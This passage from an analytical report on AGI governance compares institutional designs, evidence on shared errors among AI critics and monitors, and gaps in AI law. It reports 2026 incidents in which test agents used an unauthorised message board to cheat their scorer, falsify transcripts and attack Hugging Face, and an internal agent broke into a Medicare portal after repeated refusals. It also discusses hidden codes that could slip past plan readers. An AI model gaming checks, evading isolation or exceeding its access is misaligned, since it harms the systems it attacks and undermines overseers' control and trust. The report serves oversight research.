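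Bostrom also argues that control would be spread slightly less equally under a US government project than under a company, although people tend to assume that a government would represent the public better. A US project would exclude the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same share, to almost 1, when one person has everything. If 4.2% of the world's people shared control equally and everyone else had none, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates that share ownership worldwide, which is also very unequal, has a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92.

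The comparison works better for profits than for control. In Bostrom's example, the company issues some shares with one vote each, some with ten and some with 1,000, and the founders might receive the 1,000-vote shares. If 1% of the shares had 1,000 votes each and the other 99% had one, the owners of that 1% would hold 91% of the votes. Half the world could own shares without being able to change anything the company did. Bostrom says that voting rights should ideally be widely distributed too, but the model doesn't guarantee this.

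Foreign shareholders would also depend on the host government. The United States could forbid the company to sell its best AI abroad, which would make a Chinese or Indian stake worth much less when it mattered most. Bostrom suggests placing data centres in several countries and giving foreign governments some of the keys to them. In the August 2025 version of his paper, he argues that constitutional protection for property may be more dependable than a treaty, but concedes that the United States could, with enough political support, amend its constitution to allow a seizure.

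A reader who had turned down an early chance to invest in Anthropic objected that the model would legitimise an enormous windfall for the founders and early investors of AGI companies, who in his view had made the world less safe. Bostrom replied that governments could tax the windfall, for example with an extra 10% on incomes or capital gains above $1 trillion. A tax would address the windfall but could leave the founders' voting rights intact.

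The model combines easily with the regulators. The Millennium Project's agency could certify the licences of the companies in Bostrom's model, and protocols to a framework convention could add limits on what those companies train. This may be the model's strongest point, because governments could start before they finished designing the international rules. But safety would then depend almost entirely on the quality of those rules, which the model leaves to governments.

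### Which designs specify how the AI is built

Like Bullock's proposal, the MAGIC proposal also covers how engineers build the AI. MAGIC would favour AI that people can understand and keep within limits over today's opaque models, and Hausenloy and colleagues mention the "Open Agency model" in a footnote as one example. Their brief description separates modelling the world from planning and acting, which sounds more like Dalrymple's version than Drexler's.

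According to the footnote, such systems also can't compete with opaque models that receive more computing power. Drexler would probably disagree, but if the claim is true, an open agency could survive only where someone has banned the alternatives, and a single project would help protect it. This gives Bullock a possible reason to combine an open agency with a monopoly. The reason holds only if the monopoly enforces the design, because an institution without competitors could also take its time building a unitary agent.

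Other designs regulate particular features of the AGI. The Millennium Project's recommendations include software that pauses an AGI when it does something unexpected, and a rule that no AGI may control its own power switch without an agreed procedure. Christoph asks developers to propose "architectural constraints" that prevent rapid self-improvement without human oversight. Forethought's partners would vote on the AGI's goals and loyalties. All these rules could apply to a unitary agent. Among the designs here, only Bullock's makes the open agency central to the institution's plan.

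| Design | Who builds AGI | Number of projects | Who votes | What someone enforces | How the AI is built |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullock's Global AGI Agency | Assumes that AGI exists | One | Not settled; backers include the UN, the IEEE, governments and companies | Rules about access and information | Open agency |
| MAGIC | The consortium | One | Member states | A ban on other training runs above a limit | Safer designs, with the open agency as one example |
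| Forethought's coalition | Companies under contract | One | Member countries, with 52% for the United States | Approval for large training runs; loss of AI trade for outsiders that break the rules | Limits on goals and loyalties |
| The Millennium Project's UN AGI Agency | Licensed developers | Any number | Not settled | National licences that the UN certifies | Off switches and built-in auditing |
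| The UN-linked panel's requests | Existing developers | Any number | States in the General Assembly | Certification and future protocols | Controlled, non-deceptive behaviour |
| CIGI's framework convention | Left open | Left open | States that join | Whatever the protocols require | Left to the protocols |
| Christoph's IAIGO | A coordinated programme of states, companies and universities | Several possible, all authorised | States in three tiers, companies and civil society | A moratorium on unauthorised AGI, inspections and certification | Limits on self-improvement |
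| Bostrom's open global investment | Companies | One or more | Shareholders | The host country's laws | Not specified |

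## Does dividing the work keep AI systems under control?

Bullock's choice of an open agency rests on the claim that people can control AI systems with separate roles more easily than one agent that does everything. The evidence for this is indirect because it comes from groups of AI models that resemble an open agency only in some ways. How close the resemblance is depends on whether the roles were separate, the models were diverse, people could choose among written plans, and the monitors were independent.

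### General intelligence from many limited agents

Dividing the work does not by itself keep AI systems under control, because a group of limited systems could become an AGI without anyone planning it. *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), calls this a "patchwork AGI". It defines AGI as a system that can perform any task humans can routinely perform. In a patchwork AGI, the network of agents can perform all of these tasks, although no single agent can.

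In their example, four agents produce a financial report. One coordinates the work, another finds news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes and runs code to analyse them. None could produce the report alone. If enough agents trade skills in this way across enough fields, the network might be able to do almost anything.

Tomašev and colleagues expect the industry to move in this direction because of cost. The best model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses buy cheaper specialist models and software that sends each task to the right one. The network's density depends on how hard it is to connect agents. If common communication standards make this almost effortless, the network could grow faster than anyone can build safeguards for it.

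A network of AI systems might become an AGI without anyone noticing, since there would be no single system to test. The network might include people, setting the goals itself and hiring them for narrow jobs, such as inspecting a building or signing for a delivery. This would be the reverse of an open agency, but an inspector who only checked that people were "in the loop" could easily confuse the two.

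This argument is compatible with Drexler's 2019 report, which Tomašev and colleagues cite as a precedent. They worry mainly about networks that form spontaneously, and they accept that developers who deliberately build AGI from modules could include safeguards from the start. But the possibility of such a network complicates Bullock's assumption that the world has one AGI, controlled by an international body. If hundreds of companies owned the agents in a patchwork, the body would have no single system to take over and would have to govern the connections between systems.

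### Rules for a market of agents

Tomašev and colleagues propose governing those connections as a market, with four layers of defence: the market's own rules, minimum standards for each agent, constant monitoring, and outside regulation. The agents would trade inside a "sandbox", a controlled environment with few connections to the internet, banks or the power grid. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), an earlier paper, describes sandboxes that range from sealed to fully permeable, and warns that a permeable one could arise by accident.

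Suppose a hospital hires an agent through this market to rewrite its booking software. The agent would have a cryptographic identity tied to its legal owner. Its registered role as a programmer would give it access to the code but not to patients' records. It would post a bond and lose it if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. A tamper-proof log would record its decisions. If it suddenly began creating helpers, an automatic circuit breaker could slow it down or, in an emergency, pause all but essential activity in the market until people understood the cause.

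Prices would help keep agents under control. An agent that filled a shared database with text that was 95% redundant would pay a high fee, because it made searching worse for everyone else. A tiny tax on each message would discourage agents from flooding one another with requests. Safety checks take time and computing, so careless agents could charge less than careful ones. The market would therefore be designed to make safety certificates valuable enough to justify a higher price.

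Stopping an agent is harder in a group because it may have passed parts of its work to others, so a stop command has to reach every process the agent started. The monitors would also look for clusters of agents that have begun to work together permanently and solve problems that none of them could solve before. The conditions that trigger an intervention would stay secret, since capable agents would otherwise learn to remain just below the limit.

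Tomašev and colleagues think a system of many agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators can set rules for visible transactions but not for hidden reasoning. Drexler holds a similar view. Tomašev and colleagues also admit that agents could overwhelm or manipulate the people meant to check them, and that whoever captured the registry and the stop mechanism could use them against everyone else.

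The proposal is also still vague about how open the sandbox should be. Donnat's *Governing AI Economic Agency* divides the sandbox's boundary into six "gates": law, finance, digital services, physical equipment, scarce resources such as computing, and the labour market. Regulators can't decide about each gate separately, because the danger comes from combinations. An agent that can earn money, keep it and rent chips could expand in ways that an agent with only one of those permissions couldn't. Regulators also have to consider the agent's own abilities, because a strong planner with no means of acting needs different rules from a weak planner with a bank account.

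Neither paper tests its rules on a working market. Both the bond and the automatic contracts would rely on AI systems to judge other AI systems. Tomašev and colleagues write that the four layers would provide robust protection if their failures were largely uncorrelated. Several researchers have measured whether AI models fail together.

### Whether different models make different mistakes

An open agency gains little from a second critic that misses the same flaws as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. One dataset covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. Wrong answers picked at random would have matched 33% of the time, but the models' answers matched 60% of the time. In another dataset of 349 models,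 where most questions had ten options, the models' answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture were more likely to make the same mistakes. But accurate models also tended to make the same mistakes even when they had different makers and architectures. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had publicly described any connection between them.

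These figures show how often two models agree when both are wrong. Estimating how many flaws an open agency would miss also requires knowing how often both are wrong at once. Some wrong answers are tempting enough to fool people too. Errors in the official answers could also explain part of the pattern, because two excellent models would then both be marked wrong for giving the correct answer.

A fairer measure subtracts the agreement that would happen by chance. If two independent models are each right 90% of the time, both will be right or both wrong on 82% of questions (0.9² + 0.1²). The simplest version of the measure is

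κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

κ is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that always succeed and fail together. If two models would agree on 82% of questions if they were independent, but actually agreed on 91%, κ would be (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure so that two different wrong answers no longer count as agreement. They then had nine models mark answers written by 39 models, without giving the judges the correct answers. All nine judges favoured models that made mistakes like their own, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67% of the time, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the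 questions (51%, against 41% for the small Qwen model).

Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. This is a problem for Drexler's advice to use the strongest models as critics. A stronger critic should catch more flaws overall, but a larger share of those it misses may also escape the planner and the other critics. However, AI judges in the study of correlated errors underrated models more accurate than themselves, so a weaker critic might object to a good plan because it didn't understand it.

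Choosing critics that write differently from the model they check can reduce shared failures. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 703 pairs of models, drawn from 38 models. They collected the models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how similar the writing was using file compression, since texts that share many patterns compress better together than unrelated ones. They then tested the same models on ten other sets of questions. Shared failure was 0.167 among the pairs with the most similar writing, on a scale where 0 means that models fail together only as often as expected by chance. It was 0.086, about half as high, among the pairs with the most different writing. Similarity in the meaning of the answers barely predicted shared failure, which was 0.141 among the pairs closest in meaning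 and 0.139 among those furthest apart.

An open agency could therefore choose its critics by measuring how similar the models are, which should work better than buying one model from each company. However, the study shows only that dissimilar models fail together less often, and even the most dissimilar pairs failed together more often than expected by chance.

Studies of software suggest the same thing. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which a majority vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131, but it also cites another study in which combining models gave less than half the gain that independent failures would have produced. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that changing the prompt made almost no difference to whether programs failed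 together, and that failures were most alike on unusual inputs. An open agency that assigned three roles to the same model would probably gain little, especially in the rare situations where it most needed an independent check.

Programs that people write separately can also fail together, as they did in an experiment by Knight and Leveson cited in *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026). The problem may be worse with AI models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The usual figure for human forecasters is between 0.1 and 0.3.

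Voting is a poor way to use critics that share errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but this is little evidence of what the group knew. If each question had four options, 15 models guessing at random would include a correct answer 98.7% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁵). In Drexler's proposal, AI critics advise people instead of voting, so a lone objection can still prevent a mistake, but only if people have some way to recognise that it is right.

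*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) points out that even very different critics can fail together if they all rely on the same bad evidence. In the battery factory example, every critic might approve the cooling system because they all read the same faulty record of the river's flow. The critics need separate sources of information as well as separate models.

Real critics probably fall between the two cases calculated earlier, in which either 1 or about 50 of every 1,000 bad plans got past all three.

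### When a team does better than one agent

Few organisations would accept separate roles for safety's sake if they made AI much less capable. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of agent team, using the same tools, prompts and total computing. It tested 260 configurations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks.

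The results depended on the task. On financial analysis, single agents scored 34.9% and teams with a coordinator scored 63.1%, because several agents could investigate different sources at once. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, single agents scored 56.8% and teams with a coordinator scored only 28.2%. A single agent needed three steps to craft a wall. A team divided the job among three agents, but only one did necessary work. Of the other two, one looked up the recipe and the other checked materials that all the agents could already see.

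The most quoted result is that agents working without any checking amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for teams whose coordinator checked the work. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination problems created in the agents' transcripts, not the increase in failed tasks. The teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents did. The comparison still favours a checking stage, but by much less than the difference between 17.2 and 4.4.

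Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to make results worse once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. This is only a rough rule, since on one set of office tasks single agents scored 62.9% and teams that discussed their work scored 66.4%. They tested models from the GPT-5 generation or earlier, so if the rule holds, today's stronger models will benefit from a team on fewer tasks.

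A smaller experiment comes closer to Drexler's separation of roles. *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compared a single agent with a three-role team that included a planner and an executor. When both made the same number of calls to a model, the team scored 0.015 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, a difference that could easily be chance. When the team had two to three times as much computing, the two tied. This is disappointing for anyone who hoped that roles would raise performance, but fairly encouraging for an open agency, because Drexler separates roles for control and doing so here does not seem to have made the system perform worse.

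Some teams do much better than that. In *AgentRadio* (2026), four Claude Opus 4.6 agents that stayed aware of one another's work completed 62.1% of long tasks. Taking the best of six separate attempts by single agents cost nearly as much but gave only 37.9%. The team also beat a single agent running the newer Opus 4.8, which scored 57.2%. The gain came from constant communication between copies of one model, but Drexler wants to limit communication because it makes collusion easier. An organisation that wanted both high performance and safe critics might let its executors talk freely while keeping the critics apart.

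Better results don't guarantee safer behaviour. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (2026) compared teams of AI agents with single agents in 36 clinical tests. The teams did better on the task in 23 of them. Hallucination, where a model states something false or unsupported, changed clearly in 12, rising in eight and falling in four, all four with the same model. A hospital that chose the team with the best task score could therefore get more false or unsupported statements.

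Teams also fail in ways that single agents can't. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) examined more than 1,600 records of teams at work and identified 14 kinds of failure. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) summarises these in three groups: bad system design, agents working at cross purposes, and poor checking of results. Cemri et al. concluded that better models would not fix all of these failures, just as capable people can fail in a badly run organisation.

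*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives two examples from forecasting. In one, criticism from other agents made a correct minority view disappear. In the other, later agents gave a confident forecast without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. Both problems could affect an open agency. Critics should probably write their objections before they see anyone else's, and at least one of them should check the evidence behind a plan as well as its logic. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) adds that a software update to one agent can change how the whole group behaves, so tests run before the update may no longer apply.

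### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

These experiments mostly involve small teams that were trying to follow instructions. In July 2026, a much larger group of agents acted against instructions while OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models. OpenAI had placed the agents in separate environments that were supposed to isolate them. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents used a shared, unauthorised message board to coordinate a several-day attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

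Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI risk, worked on the investigation. In his summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents used the board to help one another cheat on their tests. About 700 agents joined the attack, which grew out of that effort. In the agents' written reasoning, the most common motive investigators found for joining was to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that the agents could trick it.

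Nobody had told the agents to form a group, and their designers hadn't intended one, but the agents divided the work among themselves. One directed a large share of the research into cheating. Others deliberately ended their own tasks to gather information for the rest. The group was far from a patchwork AGI, but it was a small version of what Tomašev and colleagues feared, a collection of agents that starts to act like an organisation.

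It was also far from an open agency. The table applies the same four questions to the main cases.

| Case | Separate roles? | Diverse models? | Could people choose among written plans? | Independent monitors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of shared errors | Only where models judged other models | Yes | No | The judges shared errors with the models they marked |
| Teams with a coordinator | Partly | No, one model per team | No | No, the coordinator belonged to the team |
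| The team with a planner and an executor | Yes | Not tested | No, the plan went straight to another system | Not tested |
| The Hugging Face agents | No, they divided the work themselves | Hardly, one model did most of it | No, nobody approved plans in advance | An automatic scorer, which the agents tried to trick |

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the models were running with reduced safeguards and that one internal research model mainly drove the incident. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model he names, accounted for about 5% of the activity. The group was therefore mostly copies of one model, and they could talk freely and interact repeatedly. Drexler expects collusion to be easy under those conditions, so the incident fits his theory quite well.

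This casts more doubt on Drexler's remedy. He would prevent collusion by limiting the channels between systems, but these agents weren't supposed to have any. According to Greenblatt, OpenAI has also said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. An open agency can be designed to keep the planner and the critics separate, but for about two months agents at a leading AI company could get around its barriers. An open agency would need to have people regularly try to break through its own barriers, and reward them for succeeding.

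The agents seemed to be aiming for high scores, and Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. A second lesson is that systems in an open agency have the same reason to study their monitors for weaknesses if the monitors are automatic and the systems gain from satisfying them. This supports the DeepMind proposal to keep the details of oversight secret, but secrecy alone is a weak defence against hundreds of agents that share what they learn.

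The records were more reliable. The investigators found no case in that week where an agent had changed the original record. Some agents did try to make their transcripts misleading, and over 7% of the transcripts contained output that an agent had deliberately falsified, although the examples the investigators saw were obvious tests. An open agency should keep its plans and logs where none of its working systems can alter them, and a government inspecting one should check this early.

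The three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from 7 to 13 July. They didn't assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. According to the technology news site The Decoder, METR says that a thorough investigation would need permission to run the models, recreate the behaviour and remove parts of the training data to see which ones caused it. Until someone does this, the incident is good evidence that isolated agents can work together against a check, but not of how often they will. It also can't show whether a mixture of different models would have behaved better.

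### How much readable plans reveal

The investigators could describe the agents' motives because the models had written out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they acted. This reasoning may become less useful, as OpenAI said in September 2026 that its newest model's chain of thought had become harder to monitor.

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* had already warned that a chain of thought can be a plausible story that a model produces after reaching a decision, and that researchers can change the content of the chain without changing the real basis for the decision. A monitor that relied on such a story would be worse than one whose conclusions were treated as guesses.

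Losing the chain of thought would hurt a unitary agent's overseers more than an open agency's. With a unitary agent, the written reasoning may be the only sign of what it will do next. An open agency's overseers can also read the plan, which a separate system has to follow. A planner can hide its reasons for choosing a supplier, but it can't easily leave the supplier out of the plan, because the system that places the orders needs that information.

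This protection has two gaps. A harmful step may look harmless to everyone who reads the plan, especially since they can't see the planner's reasoning, which might have shown that something was wrong. The executors also have to make small decisions that the plan doesn't cover. The instruction "secure the network" leaves almost everything to the system that carries it out, so overseers would again depend on that system's chain of thought. Plans for an open agency should be detailed enough to limit these decisions, even though this makes them take longer to read.

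The planner and executor could also use a private code. If they came from the same model, an odd choice of words in the plan might mean something to the executor that no human reader would notice. This would be harder if a different model rewrote the plan before the executor saw it. I don't think anyone should rely on readable plans until researchers have tried hard to pass hidden instructions through them.

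### An experiment that could settle the question

No study described here compares a unitary agent with a complete open agency on the same dangerous tasks. Such an experiment is possible. Researchers could give long projects to four arrangements, with the same total computing for each:

- a unitary agent with an outside monitor;
- a planner, critics, executors and monitors that all use one model;
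- the same roles filled by different models, chosen because they rarely fail together;
- the same mixture of models, with people choosing among the written plans.

The projects would run in a sealed simulation and would offer real opportunities to cheat. In half the runs, the researchers would train the unitary agent or the planner to pursue a harmful aim, such as diverting computing time to itself. The critics and the people wouldn't know which runs these were. The simulation would also contain an unauthorised channel between the systems, which the researchers would monitor to see whether the systems found it and what they used it for. A separate team would study each defence and keep inventing ways to defeat it, because a fixed set of attacks would soon become too easy to stop.

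The researchers would mainly measure how often a harmful action was carried out in each arrangement. They would also have to count the useful work, the false alarms and the hours people spent, because an open agency that rejected everything would look perfectly safe.

The experiment would need to be large. Suppose the unitary agent causes harm in 5% of runs and an open agency in 2.5%. Researchers would need about 900 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Rarer failures are harder to detect. Even after 3,000 runs without a harmful action, researchers could only conclude, with 95% confidence, that the true rate was below about one in 1,000. A system that controlled weapons or a national power grid would need to be shown to be much safer than that.

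The comparisons would show which part of the design matters. If separate roles filled by one model did no better than the unitary agent, dividing the roles would have little value by itself. If the mixture of models did much better, most of the benefit would come from diversity, and inspectors should test for it. If only the arrangement with people worked, the open agency would depend on those people, the part of the design that companies have the strongest commercial reason to remove.

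Even a clear result might not hold for harmful aims that develop by accident. These may be harder to catch than aims that researchers train into a model, because the researchers might leave traces that critics can learn to recognise. The result could also become outdated if models' mistakes keep growing more alike. Critics that passed the test this year might share too many blind spots with next year's planner, so someone would have to run the experiment again.

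## What existing rules leave uncovered

A government can act on what experiments reveal about open agencies only if it has some legal power over whoever runs the AI. Several laws already cover an AGI that a company sells to the public, so most proposals for a global body are only partly right to assume that present rules don't reach AGI. These laws cover much less of what armed forces do with AI, what companies do with it before a sale, and what it does in another country.

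### Laws that would already apply

No binding global treaty deals with AGI. The main laws on advanced AI classify models by the computing used to train them, not by whether they are AGI. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers developers of general models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers*. It places heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. An AGI built as one large model would probably exceed both thresholds.

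The AI Act has the widest reach, because it covers any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The provider of a systemic-risk model must test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

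Europe's power over AGI companies comes entirely from the size of its market. A company could withdraw its AGI from Europe and keep running it in Texas. Europeans would then lose the product but still face most of the danger.

The closest existing treaty is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which opened for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe can join, but the convention binds only the states that ratify it, gives them much freedom in how they deal with private companies, and provides no inspectors. It could help someone whose government used an AI system to deny them a fair hearing, but it would do little about a company training an AGI recklessly, since it mostly excludes research on systems not yet available for use.

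American states have gone further than Congress. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, credits California's SB 53 with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's framework, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The US federal government may soon have a legal definition of a term that sounds like AGI. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, an executive order of 29 September told officials to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. If the new term replaces the old one, it will have to cover ordinary AI systems such as spam filters, which would make it useless for deciding which systems need AGI rules.

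### Military and government projects

The AI Act exempts AI systems that states use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Council of Europe's convention leaves out national defence and lets its parties exempt activities that protect their national security. The UN General Assembly limited its new scientific panel and its Global Dialogue on AI governance to non-military matters.

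Exemptions like these are normal, because states rarely let outsiders inspect their armed forces. They matter more for AGI because the same system could both design medicines and plan cyberattacks. The AI Act would still apply to such a system's civilian uses in Europe. But hardly any of these rules would apply if the United States took over AGI development, as in one of the scenarios described earlier, and kept the AGI for national security.

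The laws of war come closest to filling this gap, since they apply to every kind of weapon. The first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. But the United States never ratified that protocol, and states carry out these checks themselves, usually in private. An AGI that wrote war plans or ran a weapons laboratory also might not count as a weapon.

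A new international body wouldn't automatically do better. The Millennium Project's certification scheme would leave the same gap.

### Models that never leave the company

The AI Act generally doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market. Its preamble also suggests that a company can keep a model outside the rules by using it only for internal work, as long as the work isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect the rights of people in the EU. An AI company could therefore use an AGI to do its research for a year before European law required much of the company.

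SB 53 goes further and requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, as the law firm Sidley Austin explains. Their published safety frameworks must describe how they manage that risk. Their incident reports must state whether the incident involved internal use, according to the text of the law on CounselStack.

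But the company writes the assessment, and the state receives only a confidential summary. The law also requires a public report on each new model, but only once the company makes the model available to someone else. Ziosi describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions while giving public bodies the means to verify the companies' claims. At present the approach relies much more on trust than on verification, and Ziosi accepts that California needs stronger independent evaluation and fuller reports of serious incidents.

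SB 53 also requires companies to follow their own frameworks, but they may fail to do so. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog, that OpenAI released new models without publishing the risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control. If the complaint is right, the law already covers the problem and California only has to enforce it.

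The White House Accord on Super Intelligence contains the most direct promise about unreleased models. Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. The companies promised to monitor their models during training as well as deployment, and to ensure that the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

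Each company promised four layers of control:

- technical and operational controls on its models;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

The accord is voluntary, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Business Standard adds that it sets no common testing method and creates no government-appointed auditor. A company can therefore choose its own auditor, who reports to the company's own board. A government could learn about a serious problem only if the company disclosed it. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that the accord is one page long, and Trump called the approach "self-policing".

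California is suing OpenAI, and its complaint suggests that an AI company can keep many safety incidents private. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state says this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found.

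OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring companies to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could get past someone else's security and expose confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. A company has little reason to request a rule that already binds it, so the request is fairly good evidence that existing rules don't require this monitoring.

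### Many models, each below the limit

Training-compute limits apply to each model separately. Suppose 100 specialised models work together, and each took 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Their combined total is 5 × 10²⁶, which is five times California's limit and fifty times the EU's, but no single model crosses either limit. If each model belonged to a different company with annual revenue of $100 million, the companies would together earn $10 billion a year, but none would count as a "large" developer under SB 53.

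This would be a problem for governing the patchwork AGI that Tomašev and colleagues describe. The Commission can partly address it by classifying a model below the computing limit as a systemic risk. It can consider how autonomously the model works and which tools it can use, so it might catch a modest model that directs a hundred others. But it would still be regulating one model and one provider, and each of the other 99 companies could truthfully say that its own model was harmless.

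The AI Act also regulates some AI systems according to what people use them for, however many models they contain. For example, a network of agents that screens job applicants has to meet the rules for recruitment software. Those rules concern fairness and human oversight in hiring, and don't cover whether the same network could also run a company or break into a bank.

The choice between a unitary agent and an open agency could therefore change which laws apply to a developer. An open agency that used one very large model in every role would fall under the same rules as a unitary agent that used that model, but one made of many small specialists might escape them. That would be a useful incentive if open agencies are safer, but a company could also escape the rules by splitting its system into small models without adding critics or written plans.

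### The Medicare portal

A case from June 2026 shows the gap between countries most clearly. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released to parliament.

OpenAI asked an internal agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files, listed other files, and created a small test file on the server.

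Prime Minister Anthony Albanese describes an agent that met repeated refusals and "didn't accept 'no' for an answer" in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The harm was slight, because the portal holds aggregate statistics and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal. OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

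SB 53 is the obvious place to look for a duty to report, because OpenAI is a California company. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), large developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or sooner if someone's life is in imminent danger. But the definition is narrow. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) lists harmful theft of or tampering with a model's weights, loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", which must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An AI that carries out a cyberattack without supervision meets the definition only if the damage could be that large.

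SB 53's fourth category requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's account describes an agent that got past the portal's defences, rather than one that deceived OpenAI. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), California had already decided that the much larger attack on Hugging Face didn't meet the law's reporting threshold.

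The table applies the main rules to the Medicare case.

| Rule | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Why it probably didn't apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developer to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | The harm was far too small |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developer to the state | 72 hours | It wasn't yet in force |
| The EU's AI Act | Provider to the AI Office and national authorities | Without undue delay | The agent was internal, and nothing in Europe suffered serious harm |
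| The White House accord | Internal team and auditor to the company's board | None | Nobody had signed it yet |
| Australia's rules on intrusions | Firms that suffer an intrusion to the government | 72 hours | OpenAI's agent was the intruder |

So none of these rules clearly required OpenAI to tell Australia anything. New laws may require AI companies to report the breaches they cause, according to TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026).

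Even if the breach had met California's definition, the report would have gone to state officials in Sacramento. They may share such reports with the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Foreign governments are not on that list.

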